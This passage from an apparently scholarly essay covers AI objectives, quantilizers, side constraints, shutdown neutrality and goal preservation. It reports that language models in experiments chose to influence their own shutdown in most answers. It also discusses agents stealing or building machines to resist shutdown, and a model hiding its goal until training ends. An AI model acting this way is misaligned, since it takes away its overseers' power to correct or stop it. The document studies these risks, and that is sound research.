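The theorem also assumes that the objective never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can do better by revising it. In their method, people tell the robot to optimise the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require, let it run briefly, and then choose again. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and leaves them able to revise its objective. If the robot might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, the only safe policy in the model is to switch it off at once.

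Designers could avoid all this by listing everything that matters, but that is very difficult. For this reason, Russell (2022) expects in *If We Succeed* that fixed objectives will become steadily less workable as AI moves into real applications.

### Dividing a hundred units

Adding a missing value to the objective doesn't always save it. Suppose an agent has 100 units of material to divide between paperclips and gardens, and it cares about both. If *p* units go to paperclips and *g* to gardens, let its utility be

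p + 0.9g

Suppose an agent has 100 units of resources, and each unit is worth 1 if turned into paperclips and 0.9 if turned into garden. If those values stay the same however much of each it makes, the agent maximises total value by turning all 100 units into paperclips, even though it values gardens nearly as much.

Now suppose that each value has diminishing returns, so that the agent's utility is

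√p + 0.9√g

The first few units in either use are worth much more than later ones. The agent has found the best division when moving a little more material from one use to the other would no longer help, which happens when

1/(2√p) = 0.9/(2√g), so g = 0.81p

Gardens then get about 45 units and paperclips about 55. The next table gives the gardens' share for other weights.

| Weight on gardens | Units for gardens, constant returns | Units for gardens, square roots |
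|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 45 |
| 1.1 | 100 | 55 |

If returns are constant, a small change in the gardens' weight can move all the resources from one use to the other. If value grows with the square root of the resources, the gardens get some even at a weight of 0.1. In both cases they get nothing if their weight is zero, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. Displacement therefore depends on whether returns diminish as well as on which values the agent leaves out.

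An agent's utility can also rise at different rates for different values. If its utility is p + 10√g, where p and g are the units of resources it spends on paperclips and gardens, it will spend 25 of its 100 units on gardens. It would still spend only 25 if it had a million, because every unit after that adds more utility as paperclips. So an agent may reserve a small, fixed amount for a value with diminishing returns and spend everything else it gains on an open-ended one. Whether the reserve is enough depends on the value. A park can still serve its purpose if it is small, but a wetland too small for any birds may be worthless to someone who cared about the birds.

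Predicting whether an AI agent's other values would restrain it, as Thorstad's keep him from robbing the bank, requires knowing how much weight each value has and how the worth of further gains changes as the agent gets more of what it values. Developers who score an answer by adding up points for several qualities assume that each further gain in a quality is worth the same, usually up to a maximum for that quality.

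### Goals with a ceiling

Putting a maximum on an agent's utility may not keep one goal from displacing other values. Suppose the agent gets a utility of 1 if it completes its task and 0 if it doesn't. Once it has succeeded, it can't gain more utility, but until then it can still try to raise its probability of success.

Suppose the agent's probability of success is 0.99, and taking over more computers would raise it to 0.999. The computers are then worth 0.009 to the agent. If it values nothing else and risks nothing, it takes them, for the same reason that Bostrom's paperclip agent keeps checking. But any competing value worth more than 0.009 stops it. An agent that would lose 0.01 by using other people's computers without permission leaves them alone. No larger gain in probability could outweigh that loss, since even certain success would add only 0.01. If the agent's utility were instead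 the number of paperclips it made, the computers might be worth millions, and a loss of 0.01 would not stop it.

Risk can also stop the agent. If getting caught meant being switched off and failing the task, taking the computers would be worthwhile only if the agent's chance of getting away with it were above about 99.1%. Tarsney's agents with good prospects have the same reason not to try to gain nearly absolute power.

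With a ceiling, an agent therefore gives up little of its goal by respecting other values, but the ceiling doesn't give it those values. The ceiling also helps most when the agent is already likely to succeed. If success is worth 1 and the agent has a 30% chance of achieving it, more resources could add as much as 0.7 in expected value, so a scruple worth 0.01 would rarely change the agent's choice.

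### Good enough

Other proposals change how the agent chooses. The economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong describes an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips and whose target is an expected utility of 9. Once it is 90% sure that it has built ten paperclips, it has met its target. A maximiser whose utility is capped at ten would keep counting them to become more certain.

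Armstrong doubts that the agent would remain a satisficer. It needs some plan that reaches its target, and turning itself into a maximiser is an easy one because it then doesn't have to work out in advance how to make the paperclips. It could also build a separate maximiser. Either way, the maximiser would keep making paperclips long after the tenth, and the satisficer's rule doesn't penalise that.

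This shows only that a satisficer *may* become a maximiser, which is a weaker claim than Armstrong's title. Suppose the agent can order ten paperclips from a shop that delivers 95% of the time, for an expected 9.5, or build a machine that will make a billion. Both plans are good enough, so the rule favours neither. The agent's choice depends on which plan it thinks of first or how it breaks ties, and a designer could make it consider ordinary plans first. A designer could also count the materials and effort a plan uses against it, which might rule out the machine. But an agent that looks for the best balance between a plan's benefits and the resources it uses is a maximiser again, though one with a better utility function.

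### Choosing at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, an AI design with a built-in preference for ordinary plans, while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) motivates her idea with the example of a maximiser that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution* γ, which could be the probability that a competent human trader would choose each plan. It ranks the plans by expected utility, keeps the best fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks at random from that part. Apart from a plan that falls on the boundary, the probability that it picks plan *a* is

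Q(a) = γ(a)/q if *a* is in the best fraction *q*, and 0 otherwise

No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. So for any cost that is never negative, including one that nobody thought to put in the utility function,

expected cost with the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost with the base distribution

Suppose one in 100,000 of the human trader's plans would crash the market. If *q* is 1%, the quantilizer's chance of causing a crash is at most one in 1,000. If *q* is one in 100,000, the limit is 100%, which gives no protection. The risk reaches these limits only if the plans that cause crashes are also among the most profitable.

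Designers can use a quantilizer without listing everything they care about, as long as they have a base distribution under which those things mostly turn out all right. *Explained simply quantilizers* notes that designers can adjust the fraction *q* to their tolerance for risk, since a smaller *q* makes the agent both more effective and more dangerous.

The risk also adds up over many decisions. With *q* at 1%, a thousand separate choices could cause one crash on average, whereas the human trader would cause a hundredth of one. If only one human plan in a billion would cure some disease, *q* would have to be about that small for the quantilizer to have a good chance of finding the cure, and the bound would then guarantee almost nothing. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Taylor's work and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's among studies aimed at reducing risk by limiting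 how hard a system optimises. Such limits are hardest to accept on the tasks where people most want a system to outperform them.

### Forbidden means

A side constraint protects a value without giving it a weight in the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that must keep every attribute omitted from its objective at its starting level while it optimises the rest. If the objective is suitable, anything that increases the robot's utility then also benefits people. They admit that such a robot is difficult to build, because the omitted attributes are presumably numerous and nobody knows what they all are.

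Even a constraint that protects one vase has to allow small risks, or the robot could never leave its charging dock. Suppose its engineers forbid any trip with more than a 1% chance of breaking a vase, and each trip carries a chance of 0.9%. The rule permits every trip, but after 100 of them the probability that the robot has broken at least one vase is

1 − 0.991¹⁰⁰ ≈ 60%

If the engineers count the 100 trips as one job, the same rule forbids them. The constraint depends on where one act ends and the next begins, so an agent with a strong enough reason could split a forbidden job into permitted pieces.

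The engineers could instead set a limit of 1% on the total risk over the robot's whole working life. The robot would then take the allowed risk wherever that delivered the most coffee, and it would have to stop work when it reached the limit. Until then, it would still give no weight to the vase.

Giving the vase absolute priority as a *goal* could be worse. A robot that minimised the probability of breakage before it considered anything else would always find another tiny risk to remove, so it would never get to the coffee. It might lock the room, keep the cleaners out and eventually take control of the building. A side constraint therefore has to limit the robot's own actions, rather than require it to make the world as safe as possible for vases.

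Utilities that give one thing this kind of priority are *non-Archimedean*, meaning no amount of a lesser good can make up for the loss of a greater one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* applies such utilities to safety and models shutdown as a game in which a person tells a robot which acts she prefers and whether she wants it to stop.

### Neutral about shutdown

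In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes making agents unwilling to give up anything to influence when people shut them down. Thornley calls this a third line of defence, in case developers fail both to give an agent the right goals and to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Both aims depend on complicated human preferences. For example, an agent that manipulates its user into leaving it on is resisting shutdown, but one that pleases her with good work isn't. Thornley hopes that a simpler condition will be easier to train.

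Thornley's condition is *preferences only between same-length trajectories*, or POST. A *trajectory* is roughly a possible life of the agent, up to the moment when people shut it down. The agent prefers some lives to others of the same length, but it has no preference between lives of different lengths, however good or bad they are. These missing preferences are preferential gaps like those in the money-pump debate. Thornley uses "no preference" to mean that the agent chooses at random. Developers can encourage this by giving the agent less reward each time it chooses the same length again.

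An agent that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would be no use as a safeguard. Thornley answers that outside training, a competent agent will hardly ever be certain how long it will run, whatever it does, so its actions will only change the probabilities. He then assumes that a competent agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes it has no preference between. It follows that a POST agent won't give anything up to change when people shut it down. In his example, the agent cares only about paperclips.

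| Choice | Probability of early shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

A maximiser resists shutdown because 1.8 is more than 1.2. A neutral agent only compares lives of the same length. For both short and long lives, it gets one fewer paperclip if it resists, so it allows shutdown.

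Under some further conditions, the agent maximises expected utility as if it couldn't affect how long it will run. Thornley compares the agent to a person who is certain that nothing she does will change her chance of dying at any moment. She would still save for next year, and the agent would still give up a dollar now to make three later.

The proposal covers only shutdown. While a neutral agent is running, its paperclips can displace the gardens as completely as before. Neutrality can also remove a reason to behave well. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent that cares only about its user's bank balance can earn $1 honestly, with a 1% chance of early shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99% chance. If it isn't shut down early, it makes another $100. Honest work yields $100 on average and theft only $3, but a neutral agent steals, because theft yields $1 more than honest work when both end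 in early shutdown, and $1 more when neither does.

Thornley replies that the thief will let people shut it down, and they can then retrain it to care about the law and try again as often as necessary. This is an advantage if people can undo whatever the agent did before they noticed, but it doesn't help with a first mistake that they can't undo.

A neutral agent could also block shutdown by accident, for example by building a factory on top of the only button. Or it might build a machine in advance that will resist shutdown if a coin lands the right way. In Thornley's example, this raises the average result of the agent's longer lives from 2.5 to 3.3 and leaves the shorter ones unchanged. He expects such cases to be rare or easy to spot, since these arrangements use resources and a neutral agent won't use more to hide them just to avoid shutdown.

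### Tests on language models

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tried the training method on simple agents. *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, updated in October 2026, extends it to four fairly small language models. In one training question, the model could choose shutdown after 50,000 steps with an analysis scoring 5 or 3, or shutdown after 100,000 steps with an analysis scoring 9 or 7. The reward encouraged it to pick the length at random and then deliver the better analysis for that length. All four models largely learned to do this, including on new kinds of task.

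The models then faced a choice that their training hadn't included. In one example, a model writing a legal brief had a 65% chance of early shutdown. It could cut this to 25% by spending time on a script, but its brief would then score 1 instead of 3 after an early shutdown, and 7 instead of 9 after a late one. Writing the script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent would decline. The table gives the percentage of answers in which each model chose to influence its shutdown, including on a second test where it had less to gain.

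| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, neutrality training | Small gain, ordinary training | Small gain, neutrality training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87 | 68 | 71 | 45 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98 | 93 | 91 | 73 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86 | 66 | 76 | 48 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94 | 75 | 93 | 71 |

The neutrality training moved every model in the right direction. The models still influenced shutdown at least 95% of the time when doing so improved their score at one or both lengths and lowered it at neither, so the training didn't simply make them answer at random. In an earlier version of the experiment, the order of the options partly produced the results, so the researchers reran it with the order randomised.

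But a fully neutral agent would never pay, and these models paid in about two-thirds or more of their answers on the main test. They had learned to choose between lengths fairly randomly, but perhaps not randomly enough for Thornley's argument to apply. Or perhaps they lacked the reluctance to pay for such shifts that he expects competent agents to have.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that neutrality makes agents less useful. He imagines a simple game in which pressing a button gives the agent more time to collect coins. An ordinary agent learns to press it, but a neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra time would bring, so there is no limit to how much it could lose. It still scores as fully useful on the tests, because they compare its result only with the best possible result for the length of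 game it happened to choose.

Thorstad likens the agent to a man who reasons that he shouldn't pay his taxes, because he will be better off with the money whether or not he goes to jail. The man ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley's answer to a similar example also applies here. The man prefers freedom to jail, but a POST agent doesn't prefer a long life to a short one, so by its own preferences it isn't making a mistake.

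The agent's user may well prefer that it run longer, though, if that brings in more money. How much she loses depends on who decides when the agent stops. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so a neutral robot can still avoid traffic. It gives up only what it could gain by influencing the signal, and people may want to keep that decision for themselves anyway. The thief case is more troubling, because the user loses $97 on average when her agent ignores what will make people switch it off.

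Thorstad also questions whether agents need to be neutral at all. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. The request is evidence that continuing could do serious harm, and an agent that respects people's wishes would also consider it bad in itself to ignore them.

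Thornley's proposal is meant for agents that lack this respect or have too little of it. As with the penalty for a broken vase, a large enough gain would outweigh a weak aversion to ignoring requests, unless the agent concluded from the request that carrying on would do enough harm to make stopping better.

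## Whether an agent keeps its values or turns means into ends

Thornley's thief lets people shut it down and retrain it to care about the law. Most agents with goals would have a reason to prevent the retraining. Yudkowsky's standard illustration is a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses the pill because he doesn't want anyone killed and can see that he would probably kill people if he took it. His existing concern for other people is reason enough to refuse, even if he has no special attachment to his own character.

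Gandhi's reasoning is Bostrom's argument for goal preservation applied to a person. If nothing else were involved, a capable agent would lose a value only by accident or force. But people come to want new things for their own sake, including some they once wanted only as means. The philosopher Nick Land believes that all final goals began as means, and he thinks intelligence is the goal to trust above the rest.

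### What it takes to refuse the pill

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes an agent that would never choose to alter its utility function. The agent must care only about maximising that function, be intelligent enough to predict that an action would alter it, and judge the future by the goal it has now.

In a made-up example, an agent makes 10 paperclips a day and will run for ten days. It will make 10 paperclips on the first day regardless, but that day it can also change its goal for the remaining nine days. It could switch to baking cakes, which it can do at a rate of 20 a day, or to a goal under which it gets 1,000 points a day for doing nothing.

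| How the agent judges its options | Keep paperclips | Switch to cakes | Switch to doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today only | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| All ten days, by its present goal | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| All ten days, by the goal it will have each day | 100 | 190 | 9,010 |

An agent that considers only today has no reason to protect its goal. An agent that judges all ten days by its present goal will protect that goal, as Gandhi does. An agent that judges each day by the goal it will have on that day will give itself the easiest goal available, and its owner will get no more paperclips. Everitt, Filan and colleagues analysed such differences formally in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and concluded that an agent will resist a change of goal if it evaluates the future by its current goal.

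Even an agent that plans ahead may protect only part of its goal. A commenter on *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* imagines an agent that wants to make paperclips without killing anyone and plans two steps ahead, first getting materials and then making the paperclips. If killing someone couldn't produce more paperclips in the second step, then in the first step the agent loses nothing by dropping its objection to killing. An agent that planned further ahead would usually have a reason to keep the objection.

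Foresight can also lead an agent to hide its goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a model whose actual goal differs from what its training rewards. If the model plans over a long enough period, it does what the training rewards until training ends, because otherwise the training would change its goal. It can then pursue its actual goal. Gandhi refuses the pill for the same reason, but the people training the model may be trying to correct a bad goal.

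### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to refuse the pill. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they distinguish *means-rationality* (instrumental rationality) from *ends-rationality* (choosing one's ends for reasons). The convergence thesis concerns only means-rationality. They argue that an agent that drops a goal doesn't fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

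In one of their examples, as a critic simplifies it, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. By the second day she no longer wants the wall blue, and she leaves it half finished. They argue that there is therefore no day on which she has a goal and fails to take the means to it.

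In the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan explains that the paper's claim is only that dropping a goal isn't irrational, not a prediction about what agents will do. Southan accepts that keeping a goal can be instrumentally rational, since it usually makes success more likely.

The obvious reply, which Southan, Ward and Semler call the delay objection, is that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall and decides not to press the button. They agree that an agent normally violates means-rationality if it ensures that it will later lack the means it needs. Marian would be irrational, for example, if she gave away her brushes on the first evening. But they make an exception when she gives up the goal itself, because the goal is no longer hers by the time she fails to achieve it.

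Marian's critic answers that means-irrationality consists in not taking the necessary means to one's goals, not in failing to achieve them. People can be perfectly rational and still fail, or be irrational and succeed by luck. On the first evening, Marian knows that the wall won't turn blue unless she presses the button, so pressing it is a necessary means.

The wide-scope version of the instrumental principle lets people stay coherent by giving up the end, which helps to explain why both sides have a case. If Marian stops caring about the wall at the moment she decides not to press the button, she is coherent throughout. But if that evening she still intends to finish the wall, and knows she won't finish it without the button, she is incoherent until she presses it or changes her mind. Southan, Ward and Semler are right that the principle doesn't require her to keep the goal, but it does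 apply to her for as long as she has that goal.

Whether losing her goal matters to Marian also depends on what she wants. If she wants the wall to be blue, losing the goal will prevent that as surely as losing her brushes, but if she wants only to avoid failing at whatever goals she has, losing it is harmless. Gandhi wants people not to die, so it wouldn't comfort him that after taking the pill he would no longer count their deaths as failures. One commenter complains that Southan imagines goals without desire. Southan replies that a final goal is simply one that an agent doesn't pursue for the sake of anything else, and that nobody should assume a superintelligence will care about its goals the way humans do.

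Gandhi may also be a misleading example, because he thinks killing is wrong. Southan agrees that this belief could give Gandhi a reason to refuse the pill, but argues that defenders of convergence can't rely on it, since their thesis is supposed to hold for agents with no moral beliefs. They also can't assume that the agent would be worse off without its goal, because an AI may have no well-being.

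So the timing problem weakens the claim that every rational agent must protect its goals, but has less effect on predictions about particular systems. A critic in the same discussion expects people to build AIs that judge the future by their present goals, because humans are roughly like this, current AIs seem to be too, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that aren't. Southan finds this plausible but points out that the argument no longer rests on instrumental rationality alone. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that even Gallow's sceptical analysis finds a bias towards preserving desires, which gives some support for goal preservation without assumptions about which AIs people will build.

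### How a means becomes an end

Some values change without the agent ever facing a choice it could refuse. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill observed that money is originally worth only what it can buy, yet many people come to want it for itself. Their desire to have it may be stronger than their desire to spend it, and may keep growing while they lose interest in everything it could buy. He wrote that they desire money "not for the sake of an end, but as part of the end". He thought the same could happen with power and fame.

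Mill explained this by association. Someone who repeatedly uses money to get pleasure comes to take pleasure in money itself. A young trader saving for a house by the sea might refuse a pill that would turn him into a miser, but thirty years of saving could turn him into one anyway, without his ever noticing a moment when he had to decide. The argument for goal preservation applies only to changes that an agent foresees and can prevent.

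Mill mainly used the process to explain how people can want virtue for its own sake if happiness is the only ultimate end. He argued that they first value virtue because it leads to pleasure and protects them from pain, and that it then becomes part of their happiness. He didn't regard this as a defect, and thought life would be poor if people could enjoy only what satisfied their original desires. But he also pointed out that the love of money, power or fame, which develops in the same way, can make people harmful to others, while the love of virtue makes them a blessing.

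Langosco, Koch and colleagues found something similar in a trained agent (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). They put a simple agent in mazes with keys and locked chests and rewarded it only for opening chests. Each key opened one chest. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, while the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

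Training hadn't prevented this because the reward hardly distinguished between an agent that values keys for their own sake and one that values them only for opening chests. In a maze with three keys and six chests, every key opens one more chest, so the two agents do about equally well. In a maze with six keys and three chests, the last three keys are useless, but the agent had never been trained in a maze like that.

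The agent was still good at finding keys. Fourie points out that this skill distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from other failures to generalise, in which a model may act randomly or stop working. A more capable agent with the same fault would be better at pursuing the wrong goal.

The miser once wanted money for what it could buy, but the key-collecting agent may never have wanted to open chests. If so, only the people who designed the reward saw keys as a means. The agent may not even have had a goal in any rich sense, just a tendency to move towards keys. The experiment shows that training can make an agent pursue a means past the point where it is useful, but not that a developed agent with a clear final goal would come to value a means to that goal for its own sake.

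Money, information and computing power help with a great many tasks, much as keys helped in nearly every training maze. An agent trained on thousands of such tasks might come to value them for their own sake. More varied training could make this less likely. In another game in the same paper, the coin the agent was supposed to reach was always at the end of the level during training, and the agent learned to run to the end even when the researchers moved the coin. It did this much less often if the coin had been somewhere else in even a small share of its training levels. By analogy, developers could include tasks in which extra resources are useless and collecting them carries a penalty. But developers would have to think of including such tasks, and on many realistic tasks more computing power does help.

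### Land's case for intelligence as an end

Land, who taught philosophy at Warwick in the 1990s and later became known for his neoreactionary politics, thinks all values arose roughly the way Mill's miser came to love money. In the post "Against Orthogonality", which the blogger Malcolm Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, he writes: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." A terminal value is a final goal, and hypertrophy is overgrowth. Parental love, loyalty and curiosity, for example, presumably spread because they helped our ancestors survive and have children, and people now value them for their own sake.

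Land concludes that "Omohundro drives exhaust the domain of real purposes", meaning that the instrumental goals Omohundro described are the only real purposes. He ranks intelligence first because an agent can use it to become more intelligent, and he adds that agents that do this will win out over agents that don't. Land sees intelligence as the end that all the others were leading to, whereas Bostrom saw it as a means to almost any end.

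His case combines a causal claim about where values come from, a prediction about what future agents will want, and a judgement about what is worth wanting. Each could be true without the others, and each needs a different kind of support.

### Where final values come from

Pollack finds the causal claim plausible, at least for anyone who thinks nature is all there is. But he objects to Land ruling out any search for purposes beyond nature. Pollack calls this a statement of faith, because Land can't know that such a search would fail. He also thinks that if nature is all there is, people are free to choose any goals they like, including loving their neighbours instead of pursuing intelligence.

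The causal claim needs a history of each value, showing that it was once useful and that people or animals came to hold it for that reason. This is hard to show, because not everything that survives was useful. In *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), a polemic published by the journal Triple Ampersand, the philosopher Reza Negarestani accuses Land of confusing what has been *selected* with what has been *selected for*. For instance, animals with hearts survived because hearts pump blood, and the thumping noise was a by-product. Some of the things people value may also be by-products of something useful, without having been useful themselves.

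Engineers can also give a machine a final goal directly, for example by writing "deliver coffee" into a robot's utility function, without waiting for a useful habit to become an end in itself. Land could answer that he was writing about nature, or that the coffee is a means to the programmer's own ends. In either case, the robot's goal would still be to deliver coffee, not to become more intelligent.

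Even if the claim is true, it supports Land's view less than he wants. *Instrumental succession* treats reproduction as the terminal goal that all organisms share, with their drives as means to it. But people who use contraception still want sex, and adoptive parents love children who carry none of their genes. Once a means has become an end, people may pursue it even when this works against its original purpose. A parent who dies to save a child isn't indirectly pursuing self-preservation. If overgrowth can turn sex, music, honour and virtue into ends, it can produce *varied* final goals, as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis would lead one to expect.

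### What more intelligent agents will want

Defenders of orthogonality say that Land has misunderstood their thesis. They agree that almost any intelligent agent would have reason to improve itself, but as a means to its other goals. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who offer people a large reward for every paperclip they make. People could work out how to make an enormous number, and would improve their own planning to do it, without caring about paperclips. The same planning would serve an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake, and getting better at it would not in itself make the agent stop wanting them.

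The two accounts predict different behaviour once more intelligence is no longer useful as a means. A paperclip maximiser would stop improving itself and use its remaining resources to make paperclips, whereas the kind of agent Land describes would keep improving itself. The sea squirt, which digests part of its brain once it has settled, behaves like the paperclip maximiser.

One of Land's defenders points out that curiosity and the wish to understand more seem to increase with intelligence, from thermostats through mosquitoes, rats and chimpanzees to humans. This is some evidence that the two go together in animals. But evolution produced all of these animals, and in most of them curiosity probably helped with finding food and avoiding danger, so we can't infer from them what intelligence does to the values of a mind that people trained for something else.

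To support the prediction, Land would need to identify a process that leads agents with other goals to value intelligence as an end. Reasoning alone doesn't seem to be enough, because an agent that judged the change by its present goal would usually reject it. Training might cause the change, as with the keys, if developers rewarded learning and self-improvement widely enough. Competition might also produce this result by removing agents with other goals.

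Jessica Taylor, who proposed the quantilizer, thinks that Land and the defenders of orthogonality are both wrong. After reviewing a collection of Land's posts, she set out what she calls the *obliqueness thesis*. She contrasts it with two others:

- **Strong orthogonality:** building an intelligent agent with a given goal is no harder than the goal itself makes it, so the goal and the intelligence are separate parts.
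- **Diagonality:** as agents become more intelligent, their final goals tend to converge on a single point. This is her formulation of Land's view.
- **Obliqueness:** more intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents' values the same, because agents don't divide neatly into a part that learns and a part that wants.

One of Taylor's arguments is that an agent has to express its goal in terms of what it thinks the world contains, and more intelligent agents revise their picture of the world. Suppose a man's deepest wish is to please the spirits of his ancestors, and he stops believing in spirits. He could honour their memory, look after their living descendants, or give up the goal, and his original wish doesn't determine which of these would be faithful to it. Researchers have tried to find a general way to translate old goals into new concepts, but Taylor isn't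 convinced that a satisfactory one exists.

This is also a problem for goal preservation. Gandhi knows what he is refusing when he turns down a pill that would make him a killer. But suppose he learns that insects suffer, or that a computer can run a copy of a human mind. He must then decide whether crushing a beetle or deleting the copy is killing. Even without a pill, he may sincerely try to keep his original value and still decide differently from someone who started with the same one.

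Taylor also argues that an agent's behaviour isn't enough to separate its beliefs from its values. Suppose one robot thinks there is a 40% chance of rain and rates getting wet at −5, while another thinks there is a 10% chance and rates it at −20. For both, the expected loss from going out without an umbrella is 2. In general, raising the probabilities an agent assigns to some possible worlds and scaling down its utilities in those worlds to match leaves all its choices unchanged. Since intelligence affects beliefs, she doubts that it leaves values alone. She regards this as a weaker argument, and it is, because the agent's designers may have stored its beliefs and values in separate files even if an observer can't tell them apart from outside.

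Taylor objects to diagonality on the grounds that something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible and coherent. She also appeals to *logical induction*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. When a statement can be neither proved nor disproved from a given set of axioms, the algorithm can settle on different probabilities depending on how it starts. So even an ideal reasoner of this kind keeps something of its starting point, although its probabilities for such statements shift as it makes them consistent with everything else it has worked out.

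Her position is closer to Land's than its name suggests. Her very rough intuition is that the angle between intelligence and values is 3 degrees from the diagonal, though she admits it is unclear what this would measure. A commenter preferred 60. The thesis would be more useful for prediction if someone could say which values change, and by how much, as a given system becomes more capable.

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on these questions, asked Taylor what difference her view makes in practice. If superintelligent agents can still end up with different values, only some of them good by human standards, it seems as important as ever to influence which agents people build. Taylor answered that people would have less influence than they hoped, and that what they could influence would be at best a translation of their present values. That would be a loss, but choosing between a good translation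 and a bad one would still matter a great deal.

### Whether to trust intelligence above one's values

In a post called "Will-to-Think", Land imagines a different pill, one that would vastly increase Gandhi's intelligence and might also change what he wants, perhaps radically. Gandhi can't work out the changes beforehand, because he would need the pill to do so. For Land, the choice depends on whether there is "anything we trust above intelligence" as a guide to doing the right thing. He thinks any answer except "no" is self-contradictory and historically unsustainable.

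The original pill had only a cost, and Gandhi knew what it was. Land's has a benefit as well, so even someone determined to protect his values might take it. Suppose, with invented figures, that Gandhi will prevent 100 deaths if he stays as he is. With the pill he will prevent 1,000 if he keeps his values, and cause 5,000 if he loses them. If *p* is the probability that he loses them, he should take it when

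1,000 × (1 − p) − 5,000 × p > 100

which holds if *p* is below 15%. But he has no good way to estimate *p*, and Land would also reject the calculation, because it judges the pill by the values that Gandhi has now. A more intelligent Gandhi might see that these values were mistaken.

Whether the later Gandhi is a better judge of ends than the present one depends on whether moral truths exist and intelligence helps people find them, which is the question behind Häggström's "Moral Realism Tall Order". If there are no moral truths, he is better at working out means and consequences but has no more authority about ends. Land needs some such link between intelligence and wanting the right things, but he offers no moral truth for the improved Gandhi to discover.

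Wei Dai objected that Land has left out most of the options. Gandhi could look for other ways to become more intelligent and choose the one least likely to damage his values. He could first study ethics, to better understand what it would mean to preserve or subvert a value, or try to learn which methods of thinking are likely to lead to correct philosophical conclusions. Taylor replied that the pill isn't meant to be realistic, and that thinking hard about ethics will itself change a person's values. Dai doubted that it has to, since some people think about ethics, conclude that there are no moral facts, and decide to keep the values they have.

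Dai's point holds even if Taylor is right. Someone who changes his mind while studying ethics can follow each step and stop if an argument seems bad, whereas someone who takes the pill has to accept all the changes at once. Gandhi may refuse the pill because he distrusts a process he can't check, even if he doesn't trust his values above intelligence in general.

Another defence of Land is that early humans would have understood almost nothing of our goals, yet we should be glad they didn't avoid becoming more intelligent to protect their own. We probably are glad, but we are judging by the values that the change gave us. If Gandhi had taken the original pill, he might be just as glad.

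Negarestani most directly attacks the claim about what is worth wanting. Land argues that if everything we consistently want leads through Pythia, his name for a runaway superintelligence, then Pythia is what we really want. Negarestani answers that he needs oxygen to write, but that doesn't mean oxygen is what he really wants. Land also draws on the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk's idea of roundabout production, in which people postpone consumption to build tools that let them produce more later. Negarestani replies that however roundabout the process becomes, it is still a means to something else.

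The oxygen example shows that this inference fails. As Mill said, a miser who has come to love money for itself has a new end, but everyone's need for money doesn't make everyone a miser. Likewise, the usefulness of intelligence for almost every goal can't show that people or machines already want it as an end, or that they should.

The fact that intelligent agents may outcompete the rest doesn't support Land's view either. Negarestani points out that "out-compete" describes who survives, not whether they deserve to. Land maintains that anyone who deplores the reversal of means and ends is advocating stupidity. Negarestani answers that optimising is fine, but people must still be able to ask what it is for and object to the answer. If Land treats every objection as a symptom of human weakness, he never has to show that any of them is wrong.

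Negarestani welcomes people's capacity to revise what they are, including their own standards of success, which he calls "the inhuman". But he wants each revision to be open to public criticism and repair. On that view, Gandhi could accept even radical changes to what he wants if he and others could examine the reasons for them and undo any changes that turned out badly. Land's pill fails this test because nobody can examine its effects until Gandhi has swallowed it, and by then he may no longer want to undo them.

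## Competition between agents with and without other values

Goal preservation keeps an agent's values in place but does not help the agent spread, so it cannot stop those values from becoming rare. Gandhi could refuse every pill that would change his values, and they could still nearly disappear if people without his scruples multiplied faster than people with them. The careful robots lost ground to the careless ones in the same way, though they never stopped caring about vases.

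### Rats that gave up art

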